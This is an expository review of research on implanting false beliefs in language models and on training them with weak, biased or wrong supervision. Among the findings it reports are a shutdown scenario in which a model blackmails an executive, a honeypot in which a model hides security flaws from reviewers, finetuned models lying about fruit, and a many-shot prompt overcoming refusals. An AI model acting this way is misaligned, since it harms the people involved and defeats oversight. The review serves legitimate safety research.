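Finetuning a new model for every claim is expensive, so Sutradhar and Roger trained the single model described earlier to accept whatever fact a tag states. They included some true facts so that the model wouldn't learn to associate the tag with falsehood. They also included ordinary questions with an empty or irrelevant tag, so that the model would otherwise behave normally.

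Most of their experiments used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. Its rate of belief in new facts, not counting answers that cited the tag, rose from 0.09 to 0.86. Between 100 and 10,000 training facts, each tenfold increase added about ten percentage points.

Some of this success depended on the new facts resembling the training facts. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was about 0.16 after training on 100 facts and 0.6 after 4,000. On facts from Sutradhar and Roger's own generator, the rates were 0.54 and 0.76.

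The model still sometimes wrote that "the provided facts" supported its answer, so the researchers added a stage of reinforcement learning to discourage this. The model received a reward of 1 if it acted on the false fact without mentioning the source anywhere, including in its reasoning, and 0 otherwise. After this training, it did as well on some tests as models trained separately on documents about each fact.

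It was still less robust than those separate models. In one test, a user challenged the model's answer twice, the second time claiming to have checked authoritative sources. The original model maintained the false fact to the end in 0.6% of conversations. This rose to 47% after training with tags and 55% after the extra rewards.

### Looking for signs of falsity

To examine the model's activations, Sutradhar and Roger used a "Jacobian lens". This tool estimates how activations in the middle of the network would affect the model's eventual output, and translates them into likely words. The researchers counted how many of the ten most likely words at each layer expressed falsity, such as "wrong" or "mistaken", including Chinese equivalents. These were the averages immediately after the model had processed the tag:

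| Model | Fact in the tag | Average number of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | The same false fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | Another false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained with tags | False | 0.013 |
| Trained with tags | True | 0.010 |

After training with tags, the model's activations showed almost no sign that the model represented the false fact as false. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same result, so the result was not just due to the original lens no longer working.

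But the training also reduced signs of falsity outside the tag. When the researchers placed other false statements directly in the instructions, the average number of these signs fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. Inside the tag, it fell almost to zero. The model may have come to believe the tagged facts or learned not to assess their truth.

Sutradhar and Roger are particularly cautious about the results after reinforcement learning, because the reward was almost the same as their main measure of belief. They also found flaws in earlier versions of the reward, including one that gave credit to answers that referred to the prompt indirectly. The model acted on the false facts 95% of the time, but on direct questions, 78 to 93% of those answers cited the prompt. They fixed that flaw, but couldn't rule out that the final reward had changed what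 the model said more than what it believed.

After training with tags, the larger model Qwen3.6-27B acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. It was mostly following the tag as an instruction, which is another reason for caution.

The method also failed to help in a safety test of whether convincing the model that a situation was real would change its behaviour. The larger model played an email assistant that was about to be shut down and could blackmail the executive responsible. It blackmailed the executive in 8 of 120 runs when the tag included the claim that the situation was real, and in 13 of 120 without that claim. The difference was too small to show an effect, and Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that the model believed the tag.

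### Replications and side effects

The basic result holds across many models, and greater capability didn't make them harder to mislead. Wang and colleagues found that belief in egregious claims stayed roughly constant across three Claude models of increasing capability. Slocum and colleagues tested models from three other families, ranging from one billion to 72 billion parameters, and found that larger models believed the implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. Belief was also strong in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, especially the largest.

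The research teams overlap. Rowan Wang and Samuel Marks worked on both 2025 studies, and Fabien Roger worked on the first of them and on the tag experiment. A researcher who was not an author on any of this work replicated some of Wang and colleagues' results and argued that measurement was now the main problem. He thought language models had a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check.

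*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their political views shifted less on questions further removed from the training topics, though the training still affected their results on a separate test of gender bias. The experiment involved political opinions rather than implanted facts, but it is a reason to test such facts with questions that vary in how closely they relate to the original documents.

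Document finetuning can also make a model more credulous about unrelated things. Using a test developed by Nutter and colleagues, Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%. The average was 34% for models that had each learned a single false fact from documents, and 12% for the model trained with tags. All of them still classified real things as real. Standard tests of knowledge and reasoning can fail to detect this kind of damage, and Wang and colleagues had found little change on such tests in Claude and Llama.

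### Models that recognise the test

Behavioural tests may be less informative for models with situational awareness, the ability to recognise whether they are being trained, tested or used. A model that knew its developers wanted it to believe a falsehood could give the expected answers without believing it.

One participant in an online discussion of Wang and colleagues' work had taught models false facts in his own research. He considered the behavioural tests decent evidence about current models, but doubted that anyone could rely on them for powerful, situationally aware ones. He proposed a stricter test, in which developers would teach a model 100 false facts and then train it to recognise 50 of them as false. If the model could then identify the other 50 as false, it must have kept some information that distinguished implanted claims from genuine knowledge. He thought the models in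 Wang and colleagues' study would fail this test by identifying the other 50.

Slocum and colleagues' specially trained probes are a limited version of this test, since they also look for a difference that carries over to new facts. Although the probes were simple, they detected most of the false facts. Training the whole model to find the difference would be a more powerful search and might expose some of the falsehoods the probes missed.

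The researchers also tested whether knowing about the method protects a model from it. They trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of Wang and colleagues' article before implanting a false claim, and they added the article to the instructions of models that already believed one. Neither step weakened the models' belief in the false claims. The original Llama often rated the training documents as obviously machine-written, yet training on them still changed its beliefs.

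During training, a future model might use its ability to recognise suspicious text, or treat the documents as a role to play. Role-playing is possible in principle, since instructions to pretend kept models from believing false facts taught through conversations. With documents, the same instructions reduced belief but did not block it.

### The dispute over deliberate falsehoods

Wang and colleagues developed the method because false beliefs could replace dangerous knowledge, expose models with harmful goals, or mislead such models about how closely people monitor them. Researchers could also give a model false beliefs about its situation and study how it behaves.

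To test whether false facts could replace dangerous knowledge, the researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku false instructions for making ricin, methamphetamine and Molotov cocktails, and for breaking into a high-security biological laboratory. They then overcame its refusals with a prompt containing 400 examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Claude almost always gave the false instructions, such as a Molotov cocktail recipe that used orange juice, baking soda and crushed mint.

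The model became somewhat less safe. Its score on a test of refusing harmful requests fell from 0.96 to 0.90, and another attack overcame its refusals but not the original model's. The answers it gave under that attack were still false. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a determined user might check the answers against other sources, and that a model with search tools might find the correct information itself.

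They also tried a honeypot, a situation designed to make a harmful model reveal itself. They instructed a model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote, and implanted the belief that human reviewers always skip code marked with an "ignore" comment. The model sometimes added these comments, which would have shown reviewers where to look, even though it recognised the claim as false when asked to compare it with the truth. But putting the claim in the model's instructions also led it to add them, so this experiment didn't show that document finetuning was necessary.

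Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, argued that deliberately misleading models was a bad idea. He expected it to create an adversarial relationship and make models more paranoid. He also thought the beliefs models learned this way would be superficial, and compared them to party members in Soviet Russia who could repeat claims from *Pravda* at the right moments without truly believing them.

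Marks considered the question unsettled but disagreed that the beliefs were necessarily superficial. The researchers had trained the chatbot on ordinary-looking documents, rather than training it to recite the beliefs, yet it applied them in conversation. It also kept answering according to them when told about the method and asked for the truth. Another participant doubted that the method could fool a superintelligence, because the invented world would need to be consistent even in its indirect consequences. For instance, if cakes required frozen butter, cooks would shop differently.

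Marks accepted the concern about trust for models that the public uses, but thought disclosure would remove most of the harm. He compared disclosure to a virology professor announcing on the first day that the course will contain some false information to frustrate anyone planning to build a weapon. Students might still trust her on other subjects. Wang and colleagues recommend caution outside research. They suggest that developers who use the method on a widely deployed model tell the model and the public that they have done so, without necessarily revealing the false claims.

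Kulveit found this less reassuring. He accepted that pretraining text and users' messages inevitably contain lies, but regarded finetuning as one of the few ways for developers to give a model trusted information. If developers tell a model that they sometimes lie through finetuning, it might learn to doubt everything it receives that way. He also doubted that developers could easily keep research separate from public use. Researchers often design safety experiments to resemble real deployment, so a deployed model might suspect that it was in an experiment and so distrust its developers.

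Marks conceded that this was a serious problem. Developers might one day want to make agreements with AI systems, and the systems would need to believe the developers' promises. He thought researchers had already lost much of their chance to earn models' trust in laboratory tests, where researchers routinely tell models false things, but he hoped to preserve the trust of models that believe they are acting in the real world.

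He also asked whether a narrower disclosure would do less damage. Developers could tell a model that they had added false virology textbooks to its training data but had not deliberately misled it about anything else. This would give the model a reason to limit its distrust to virology, if it believed the disclosure, which would come from the developers who had misled it. Slocum and colleagues found that models kept their implanted beliefs after learning about the method, but a model could keep those beliefs and still trust its developers less.

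## Experiments with weak or biased supervisors

Wang and colleagues knew that the claims they taught were false. Many teachers believe the false labels they give, because the task is too hard for them or because they have a bias they don't know about. The learner may also be more capable than the teacher. To study such teachers, researchers usually use a program in the teacher's place, so that they can count its mistakes.

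### A weak model teaches a strong one

Future AI systems may write code that no person can reliably check. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by letting a small language model stand in for the human supervisor:

1. They finetuned a small pretrained model on correct labels and had it label new examples.
2. They finetuned a much larger pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included.
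3. They finetuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

The result of the last step is the ceiling. They then calculated how much of the distance between the teacher and the ceiling the student had covered:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the small model correctly classifies 60% of recipes as sound or faulty, and the large model reaches 90% when trained on correct labels. If the large model reaches 72% when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered (72 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 40% of the gap. If it copied the small model exactly, it would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

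The models belonged to the same family as GPT-4, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. Students nearly always did better than their teachers. On 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the teacher was almost as strong as they were, but close to nothing when the teacher was one of the weakest. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, as a reward model does, students usually recovered only about 10%.

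Burns and colleagues attribute the successes to what the student learned in pretraining. If the student can already do the task, the labels only have to indicate which task to do. They therefore tried an extra training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when these differ from the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made smaller students slightly worse. Training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, helped on chess but did little for the language questions and nothing for the reward models.

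The experiment may be easier than the real problem. The pretraining text contained many correct human answers to tasks like these, but nobody has written down the answers to questions beyond human ability. Burns and colleagues also point out that future models will probably know a lot about how people behave. The student models in the experiment may have known little about the mistakes small language models make, which would make those mistakes harder to copy than human ones.

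### From correction to imitation

The training objective asks the student to match the teacher, so the student improves on the teacher only as long as it fits the labels imperfectly. In the recipe example, the teacher gets 60 of every 100 recipes right and 40 wrong. With invented numbers, a longer training run might go like this:

| Stage of training | Teacher's 60 right answers matched | Teacher's 40 mistakes copied | Student's accuracy | Gap recovered |
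|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 54 | 22 | 72% | 40% |
| Later | 58 | 32 | 66% | 20% |
| Perfect imitation | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0% |

The student agrees with more and more of the teacher's labels, from 76 to 90 to 100, while its accuracy falls. Once it answers correctly wherever the teacher does, most of the remaining disagreements are on questions that the student has right and the teacher has wrong, and the teacher's labels on those questions have the most influence on gradient updates.

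Burns and colleagues observed this decline in the reward models. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then dropped well before the end of its first pass through the data. Since it had not seen any label twice, it must have been learning patterns in the teacher's mistakes rather than memorising individual labels. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points to the share of the gap recovered, and about 15 points on the language questions. Finding that moment required correct labels, which the supervisor of a superhuman system would not have. Using the teacher's own labels to decide when to stop gained only about a third as much on the language questions.

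Larger students had more capacity to fit the teacher's mistakes but copied fewer of them than smaller students did. This went against the expectation that more capable learners come to predict their teachers more closely. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may have difficulty fitting another model's errors with limited finetuning data. In early tests with different kinds of error, students outperformed their teachers by more when the errors were harder to imitate.

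*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses when such a best stopping time exists in simple networks that train only their last layer. The student learns each component of the true pattern at its own speed and picks up the noise from the teacher's limited features more slowly, so it can gain by stopping after it learns the pattern but before it picks up the noise. Different components may need different stopping times, in which case no single time suits them all. If the teacher could not represent some component, stopping early can still reduce the error by a constant factor but cannot recover that component.

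The number of labels can matter in the same way as the length of training. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a linear student that always trains to completion. The student beats its teacher only if the number of labels falls within a middle range, because too few carry little information and too many pass on the teacher's noise. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against excessive training. It proves that, in one regression setting and under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

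### Learning which labels to trust

Stopping early weakens the influence of good and bad labels alike. Another approach is to remove the bad labels before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to estimate the probability that each of the teacher's answers is right. The network takes as input the teacher's internal activations at the last token of the answer, and it is trained on questions with an answer key. The researchers then apply it to other questions, which they treat as having no answer key, and train the student only on the answers with the highest scores. Because this filtering happens before the student is trained, the student plays no part in deciding which answers to trust.

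They tested the method on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday life, competition mathematics and chess puzzles. For the multiple-choice questions, the filter learned from one benchmark and had to work on five others. For mathematics, it learned from easier problems than the ones it later filtered. The chess puzzles for both steps came from the same collection. These are some of the results, with accuracy in per cent:

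| Task | Teacher and student (billions of parameters) | Teacher | Student before training | After unfiltered labels | After trusted labels | After correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | OLMo2, 1 and 13 | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen3, 0.6 and 14 | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3, 1.7 and 8 | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
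| Chess | OLMo2, 1 and 13 | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess | Qwen3, 0.6 and 14 | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

On the multiple-choice questions, trusted labels were statistically as good as correct ones, or better, for six of the eight students. On chess, trusted labels were much worse than correct ones for the larger OLMo2 students.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure progress from the student's accuracy before training, while Burns and colleagues measure it from the teacher's accuracy. The two measures can give very different results. In the first row of the table, unfiltered labels improved the student by only 0.9 points, which is 12% of the improvement from correct labels. By the older measure, the student recovered 83% of the gap, but it had nearly all of that ability before training. For the same pair of models on chess, where the untrained student scored zero, the newer measure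 gives 70% and the older one 38%.

In the last row, trusted labels beat correct ones. Most of this advantage came from the choice of puzzles, since the student still scored 43.6% when the researchers kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official answers. The filter favoured easier puzzles, which explained part of the gain for smaller students but not for larger ones. About 5% of the trusted moves differed from the official answer, but a chess engine often rated the teacher's move as stronger, so some of these "errors" were mistakes in the answer key. Repeating the process, with each student becoming the next teacher, brought the 14-billion-parameter student to 48.2%.

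Developers still have to decide how much trust is enough. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest checking a small sample of labels and accepting a trust threshold only if

r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

is below the error rate that the developers will tolerate. Here r is the share of wrong labels among the n checked labels above the threshold, and δ is the accepted chance that the true share is higher than the formula gives. Suppose 5% of the checked labels are wrong, δ is 0.05 and the limit is 10%. With 1,000 checked labels the formula gives 8.9%, so the threshold passes. With 100 it gives 17%, so it fails. In their own test with a 10% limit, the rule kept 16% of the labels. The guarantee holds for a single threshold fixed in advance and weakens if developers try many.

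The filter needs a trustworthy answer key for a related task. If the key contained the teacher's misconception, the filter would learn to treat that misconception as correct. The filter became less reliable when the format changed, for instance from multiple choice to chess. It also can't read the activations of a human teacher, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

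### Which mistakes the student inherits

A filter like this ranks labels by how likely they are to be right. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, argue that accuracy is the wrong standard for choosing a teacher, because a student inherits only the mistakes it can represent. They study students that learn linearly, such as a simple output layer on top of a fixed network. Such a student copies those mistakes in full and filters out the rest. In terms of average squared error,

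teacher's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + A,

where A is the error that the student would make even with perfect labels. The student therefore beats its teacher when the filtered part is larger than A.

In Li and Cai's example, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two different worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This would happen, for instance, if A were 2 and the teacher's error had parts of size 4 and 1. A student that inherits only the smaller part has an error of 1 + 2 = 3, while one that inherits only the larger part has an error of 4 + 2 = 6, which is worse than its teacher's. A less accurate teacher can be the better choice, because a teacher with an error of only 3, all of it inherited, would leave the student with an error of 5 rather than 3.

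Comparing the teachers with one another doesn't show which one to choose. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the truth differs but each of two teachers gives the same answers in both. Training on the first teacher's answers raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one world and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. Even unlimited unlabelled data wouldn't let a learner tell the two worlds apart, much as Kearns and Li's adversary made two rules impossible to distinguish.

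Developers can find a good mixture of teachers with a modest number of correct labels, because the best mixture of m teachers requires estimating at most m − 1 numbers, however complicated the student is. The expected extra error from choosing the mixture imperfectly is at most v²(m − 1)/n, where n is the number of correct labels and v² is a bound on their average squared size. With five teachers, 200 correct labels and v² = 1, this bound is 0.02.

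In a simulated group of teachers whose errors had no particular direction, the ranking by accuracy correlated at 0.70 with the ranking by usefulness to the student. When the errors had structure, the correlation fell to 0.34. All the experiments are simulations, and Li and Cai leave open how often real teachers' accuracy and usefulness diverge this much. Their equations don't cover ordinary finetuning of a whole language model because it isn't linear.

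### How much label error finetuning tolerates

The teacher's overall error rate still gives a rough idea of how much its false labels harm the student. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) finetuned a model of about 395 million parameters that picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. A language model had written all 2,818 training examples. With the original labels, the finetuned model got 86.9% of 1,065 new examples right. Replacing 10% of the training labels with random wrong ones had no detectable effect. Replacing 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, and replacing 40% lowered it by 8.7.

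Consistent errors did more than twice as much damage. When Khan and Misri replaced 20% of the labels by always swapping an option for the one most easily confused with it, accuracy fell by 7.4 points. The experiment can't separate the effects of consistency and plausibility, because Khan and Misri didn't try swapping each option for a fixed but implausible one. Most conditions were run only once, so small differences mean little.

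Khan and Misri also had another language model label the test examples, and it disagreed with the original labels on 3.5% of them. In about half of the disagreements over which option to choose, it picked the easily confused option, so real labellers' errors may be closer to the harmful, consistent kind than to the random kind. They estimate that, at a rate of 3.5%, random errors would lower performance by 0.1 points and consistent errors by 1.3 points.

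*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports how increasing the share of wrong labels affects three language models. For sentiment, the researchers switched the labels of reviews between positive and negative. For questions about a passage, they replaced the answer with one taken at random from another question.

| Model and task | Correct labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
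|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sentiment (% right) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 0.5B, sentiment (% right) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment (% right) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, questions (F1 score) | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |

Llama 2 classified sentiment better with 30% wrong labels than with none, and answered questions better with 40% than with 30%, so the individual results are not very reliable. Performance generally fell slightly with 20% wrong labels and often fell a lot with 40%. Spelling and grammar mistakes in the input text had little effect by comparison.

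With 40% of sentiment labels reversed at random, a learner like Angluin and Laird's could still find the true rule with about 25 times as much data, but a developer who finetunes on a fixed set of examples doesn't have that extra data. Testing with random reversals may also make models look more robust to false labels than they are. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which BERT, an older language model, coped well with artificial label errors but much less well with realistic ones that depended on each example's content.

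### Falsehoods for a biased judge

These accuracy figures don't show whether a model that gives the teacher's wrong answer has come to believe it. In the summer of 2023, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues tried to find out by giving models a teacher that was wrong about one subject (*Tall Tales at Different Scales*). The models answered questions about short passages, and another model, based on Llama 2 7B, acted as the teacher by judging whether each answer was true. The researchers had trained this judge on correct labels for most subjects but reversed every label for questions about fruit, so it was generally reliable but consistently wrong on that subject.

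The researchers finetuned several models on about 2,600 examples, either by showing them answers the judge had approved or by using the judge's approval as a reward. Larger models learned to give false answers only about fruit, and needed fewer fruit questions to do so. When all the training questions were about fruit, the models gave false answers on other subjects too. Llama 2 7B was then truthful in only 15% of its answers, and GPT-3.5 in 13%.

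To test whether the finetuned GPT-3.5 believed its answers, Hofstätter and colleagues changed the passage and checked whether the answer changed. The model answered that apples have a lot of potassium when, according to the passage, they have little, and that they don't have a lot when, according to the passage, they do. A model that simply believed apples are rich in potassium would have given the same answer both times. This model reversed its answer to keep contradicting the passage, which it could only do by using the passage's content. The researchers conclude that such a model is lying, in the sense that it states something other than what it accepts as true.

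The test is uninformative when a model's answer stays the same. GPT-3.5 answered that bananas are green whether the passage called them yellow or green, so the researchers tried situations where the colour affected a decision. When asked what a child who loves yellow should paint, the model suggested an apple, as if it believed that bananas weren't yellow. But it suggested a banana when asked for something to add a splash of yellow to a still life. It had either a muddled belief or different beliefs in different contexts.

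Prompting also suggested that the models could still answer correctly. Two examples of truthful answers raised the truthfulness of the Llama model from 15% to 48% and that of GPT-3.5 from 13% to 27%. The examples contained no facts about fruit, so they must have restored a way of answering that the training had suppressed. Asking "Are you sure?" was less useful. The finetuned GPT-3.5 replied that apples are "definitely square", and when shown a correct answer, it apologised and withdrew it. The training had never included such follow-up questions, so the false answers had spread to a new kind of request.

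The researchers didn't measure belief across the whole test set, so the claim that the models don't believe their falsehoods rests on selected examples of this kind. The potassium test also concerns a sentence that the researchers could rewrite at will. It shows that the model responds to the passage, but a model that had learned to negate any passage about fruit would pass without holding any lasting belief about apples. The test also doesn't establish an intention to deceive. The researchers infer that intention from the purpose of the training, which was to have answers judged truthful, and they describe the argument as informal.

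### Models that err only for Bob

Researchers can look for a model's knowledge in its activations instead of inferring it from its answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) finetuned models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained the name Bob. In Bob's prompts, a city counted as in the Northern Hemisphere if it lay east of Greenwich, and a film or product review counted as positive if it contained any word from a list of positive words. They finetuned eight pretrained models of up to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 such tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models.

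The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts. Because the model answers Alice correctly, such a probe could learn to detect either the right answer or whatever answer the model is about to give. They tested the probes on Bob's prompts, where the two differ. In the middle layers of the network, the probes usually still indicated the right answer when the model gave the wrong one. In later layers they sometimes followed the model's output instead, so the researchers used the earliest layer at which a probe performed nearly as well on Alice's prompts as the best probe from any layer.

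Each probe's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. In the hardest test, the probes were trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's difficult ones. A probe that follows Bob's mistakes scores 0.53 on this test, and one with full access to Alice's answers scores 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about three-quarters of the gap between them. Without the increase in difficulty, it recovered 89% of the gap. More capable models gave better results. A separate detector, trained only on normal activity from Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's prompts from Alice's with a score of 0.95.

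So a model can learn to give a teacher's false answers without losing the information needed for the right ones. But half of these models' training rewarded correct answers, which made that information useful to keep. It would not be useful if the teacher made the same mistake in every context. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, every training document about an implanted fact gave the false version, and an ordinary truth probe usually classified that version as true. The two studies used different models and training methods, but the contrast suggests that whether the truth can still be recovered from a model depends partly on what the rest of its training rewards.

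A probe that finds the correct answer in the model's activations also doesn't show that the model believes that answer or uses it for anything. When the prompt mentions Bob, the model's answers don't rely on it. For some tasks, the prompt even asked whether Bob *thinks* that a city is in the Northern Hemisphere. An answer that is wrong about the city then correctly reports what Bob thinks, so the model may have learned to describe a mistaken person rather than to lie or to be mistaken itself.

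*Split Personality Training* (2026) draws out such knowledge by training a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, where earlier methods used an external probe. *MechELK* (2026) applies the quirky-model design to models as large as Llama 3 70B, nearly six times the size of the largest model Mallen and colleagues used. It also measures how often a method reports hidden knowledge that the model doesn't have, an error Mallen and colleagues' design did not test for. This error matters when nobody knows in advance whether a model is hiding the right answer or never had it.

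## Experiments with wrong rewards in reinforcement learning

Mallen and colleagues' models learned Bob's mistakes from training examples that contained them. In reinforcement learning, the reward scores answers the model wrote, so a wrong reward can only strengthen or weaken something the model already does.

### One update with four answers

Suppose a model has to convert 350°F to Celsius, and it samples four answers. Two of them reach the right figure, 177°C. Another forgets to subtract 32 and gets 194°C, and the last subtracts 32 but then halves the result and gets 159°C. Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant, which compares each answer with the others in its group. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, give the formula for what researchers call an answer's advantage:

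advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the answer, and a negative one lowers it. If the verifier gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean and the standard deviation here are both 0.5, so the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1. A single flipped mark changes all four pushes:

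| Answer | Correct marks | Second answer wrongly rejected | Third answer wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177°C (right) | +1 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| 177°C (right) | +1 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| 194°C (wrong) | −1 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| 159°C (wrong) | −1 | −0.58 | −1.73 |

Rejecting a right answer is a false negative. Training then makes that answer less likely, along with the mistakes, but it reinforces the other right answer more strongly, so 177°C still becomes more likely overall. When a wrong answer is accepted, which is a false positive, training reinforces forgetting the subtraction as strongly as it reinforces the correct method.

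If all four marks are the same, every advantage is zero, so the model learned nothing from the answer key that wrongly listed 450°F. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label inactive if the model never produces that answer, and active if it sometimes does. A wrong label of 194°C would be active here. That answer would get an advantage of +1.73, and the other three, including both right ones, would get −0.58.

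A language model gives every text some probability, but in practice the wrong answer matters only if it turns up among the samples. An answer with a probability of 1% appears at least once in eight samples about 8% of the time.

### Models that improved on wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward. For one of them, they sampled 64 answers to each training question, kept only the questions where the most common answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for giving that wrong answer. For another, they tossed a coin. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. After 300 training steps, it had improved by these amounts:

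| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| The most common answer, only where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when rewarded for wrong answers, but wrong and random rewards generally left Llama 3 and OLMo2 models no better or made them worse. The two OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained much less on AIME 2025, a competition held after its training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

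The wrong labels didn't teach the model wrong mathematics, perhaps because mistaken answers to different questions had too little in common for it to learn a general rule from them. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels were close to the right answers, so the reward reinforced working that was mostly sound. They also suggest that the labels partly rewarded format, since the verifier could only match an answer it could find. Some of the labels may also have been right. Zhu and Kang also built wrong labels from a model's mistakes, and 16.4% of those labels were actually correct, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026).

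### Habit, memory or the training algorithm

Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers to MATH-500 contained code, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. It got 61% of problems right when it wrote code and 28% when it didn't. Wrong and random rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more. On average across the rewards, problems on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58% of the improvement. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, but the same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

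But the habit can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers gave no reward to any answer containing Python, training on wrong labels still helped just as much on MATH-500, though less on harder problems.

Another possibility is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave the model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model could complete any problems from a newer set. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

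This is good evidence that memory contributed to the MATH-500 results. However, the new test differed in other ways. The problems were long calculations, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers, so a habit that helps with competition problems might have been of little use.

Part of the improvement was also only apparent. Wu and colleagues found that much of the gain from training came from adapting to the standard chat formatting, and that the untrained model did much better without it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of research in this area, arguing that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

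*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the effect to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got the question wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what the paper sets out to explain.

A third explanation is that GRPO itself could turn random rewards into a consistent push. GRPO limits how far training on one batch of answers can move a token's probability, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its starting value. Random rewards push each token up and down equally on average, but once a token has moved past a limit, GRPO ignores further pushes in that direction and applies only those in the opposite direction. For a token that starts at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and their effects balance. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach,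 so only the lower limit has an effect, and it counters falls. Likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely, and so do the habits or memories they belong to.

When Shao and colleagues turned this clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* gives clipping as the main explanation and warns that such gains may not reflect real improvement in ability. This is compatible with the other two explanations, since clipping can only amplify something already present. Clipping explains less about the effect of wrong labels, because they favoured particular answers, while random rewards push equally in both directions.

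Chen and colleagues dispute the clipping explanation. They calculate that the bias is too small to be a useful learning signal, and that clipping mainly makes a model's answers less varied, which doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. They also report that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models. Leaked problems in Qwen2.5-Math can't explain those gains. But they also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes did harm. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

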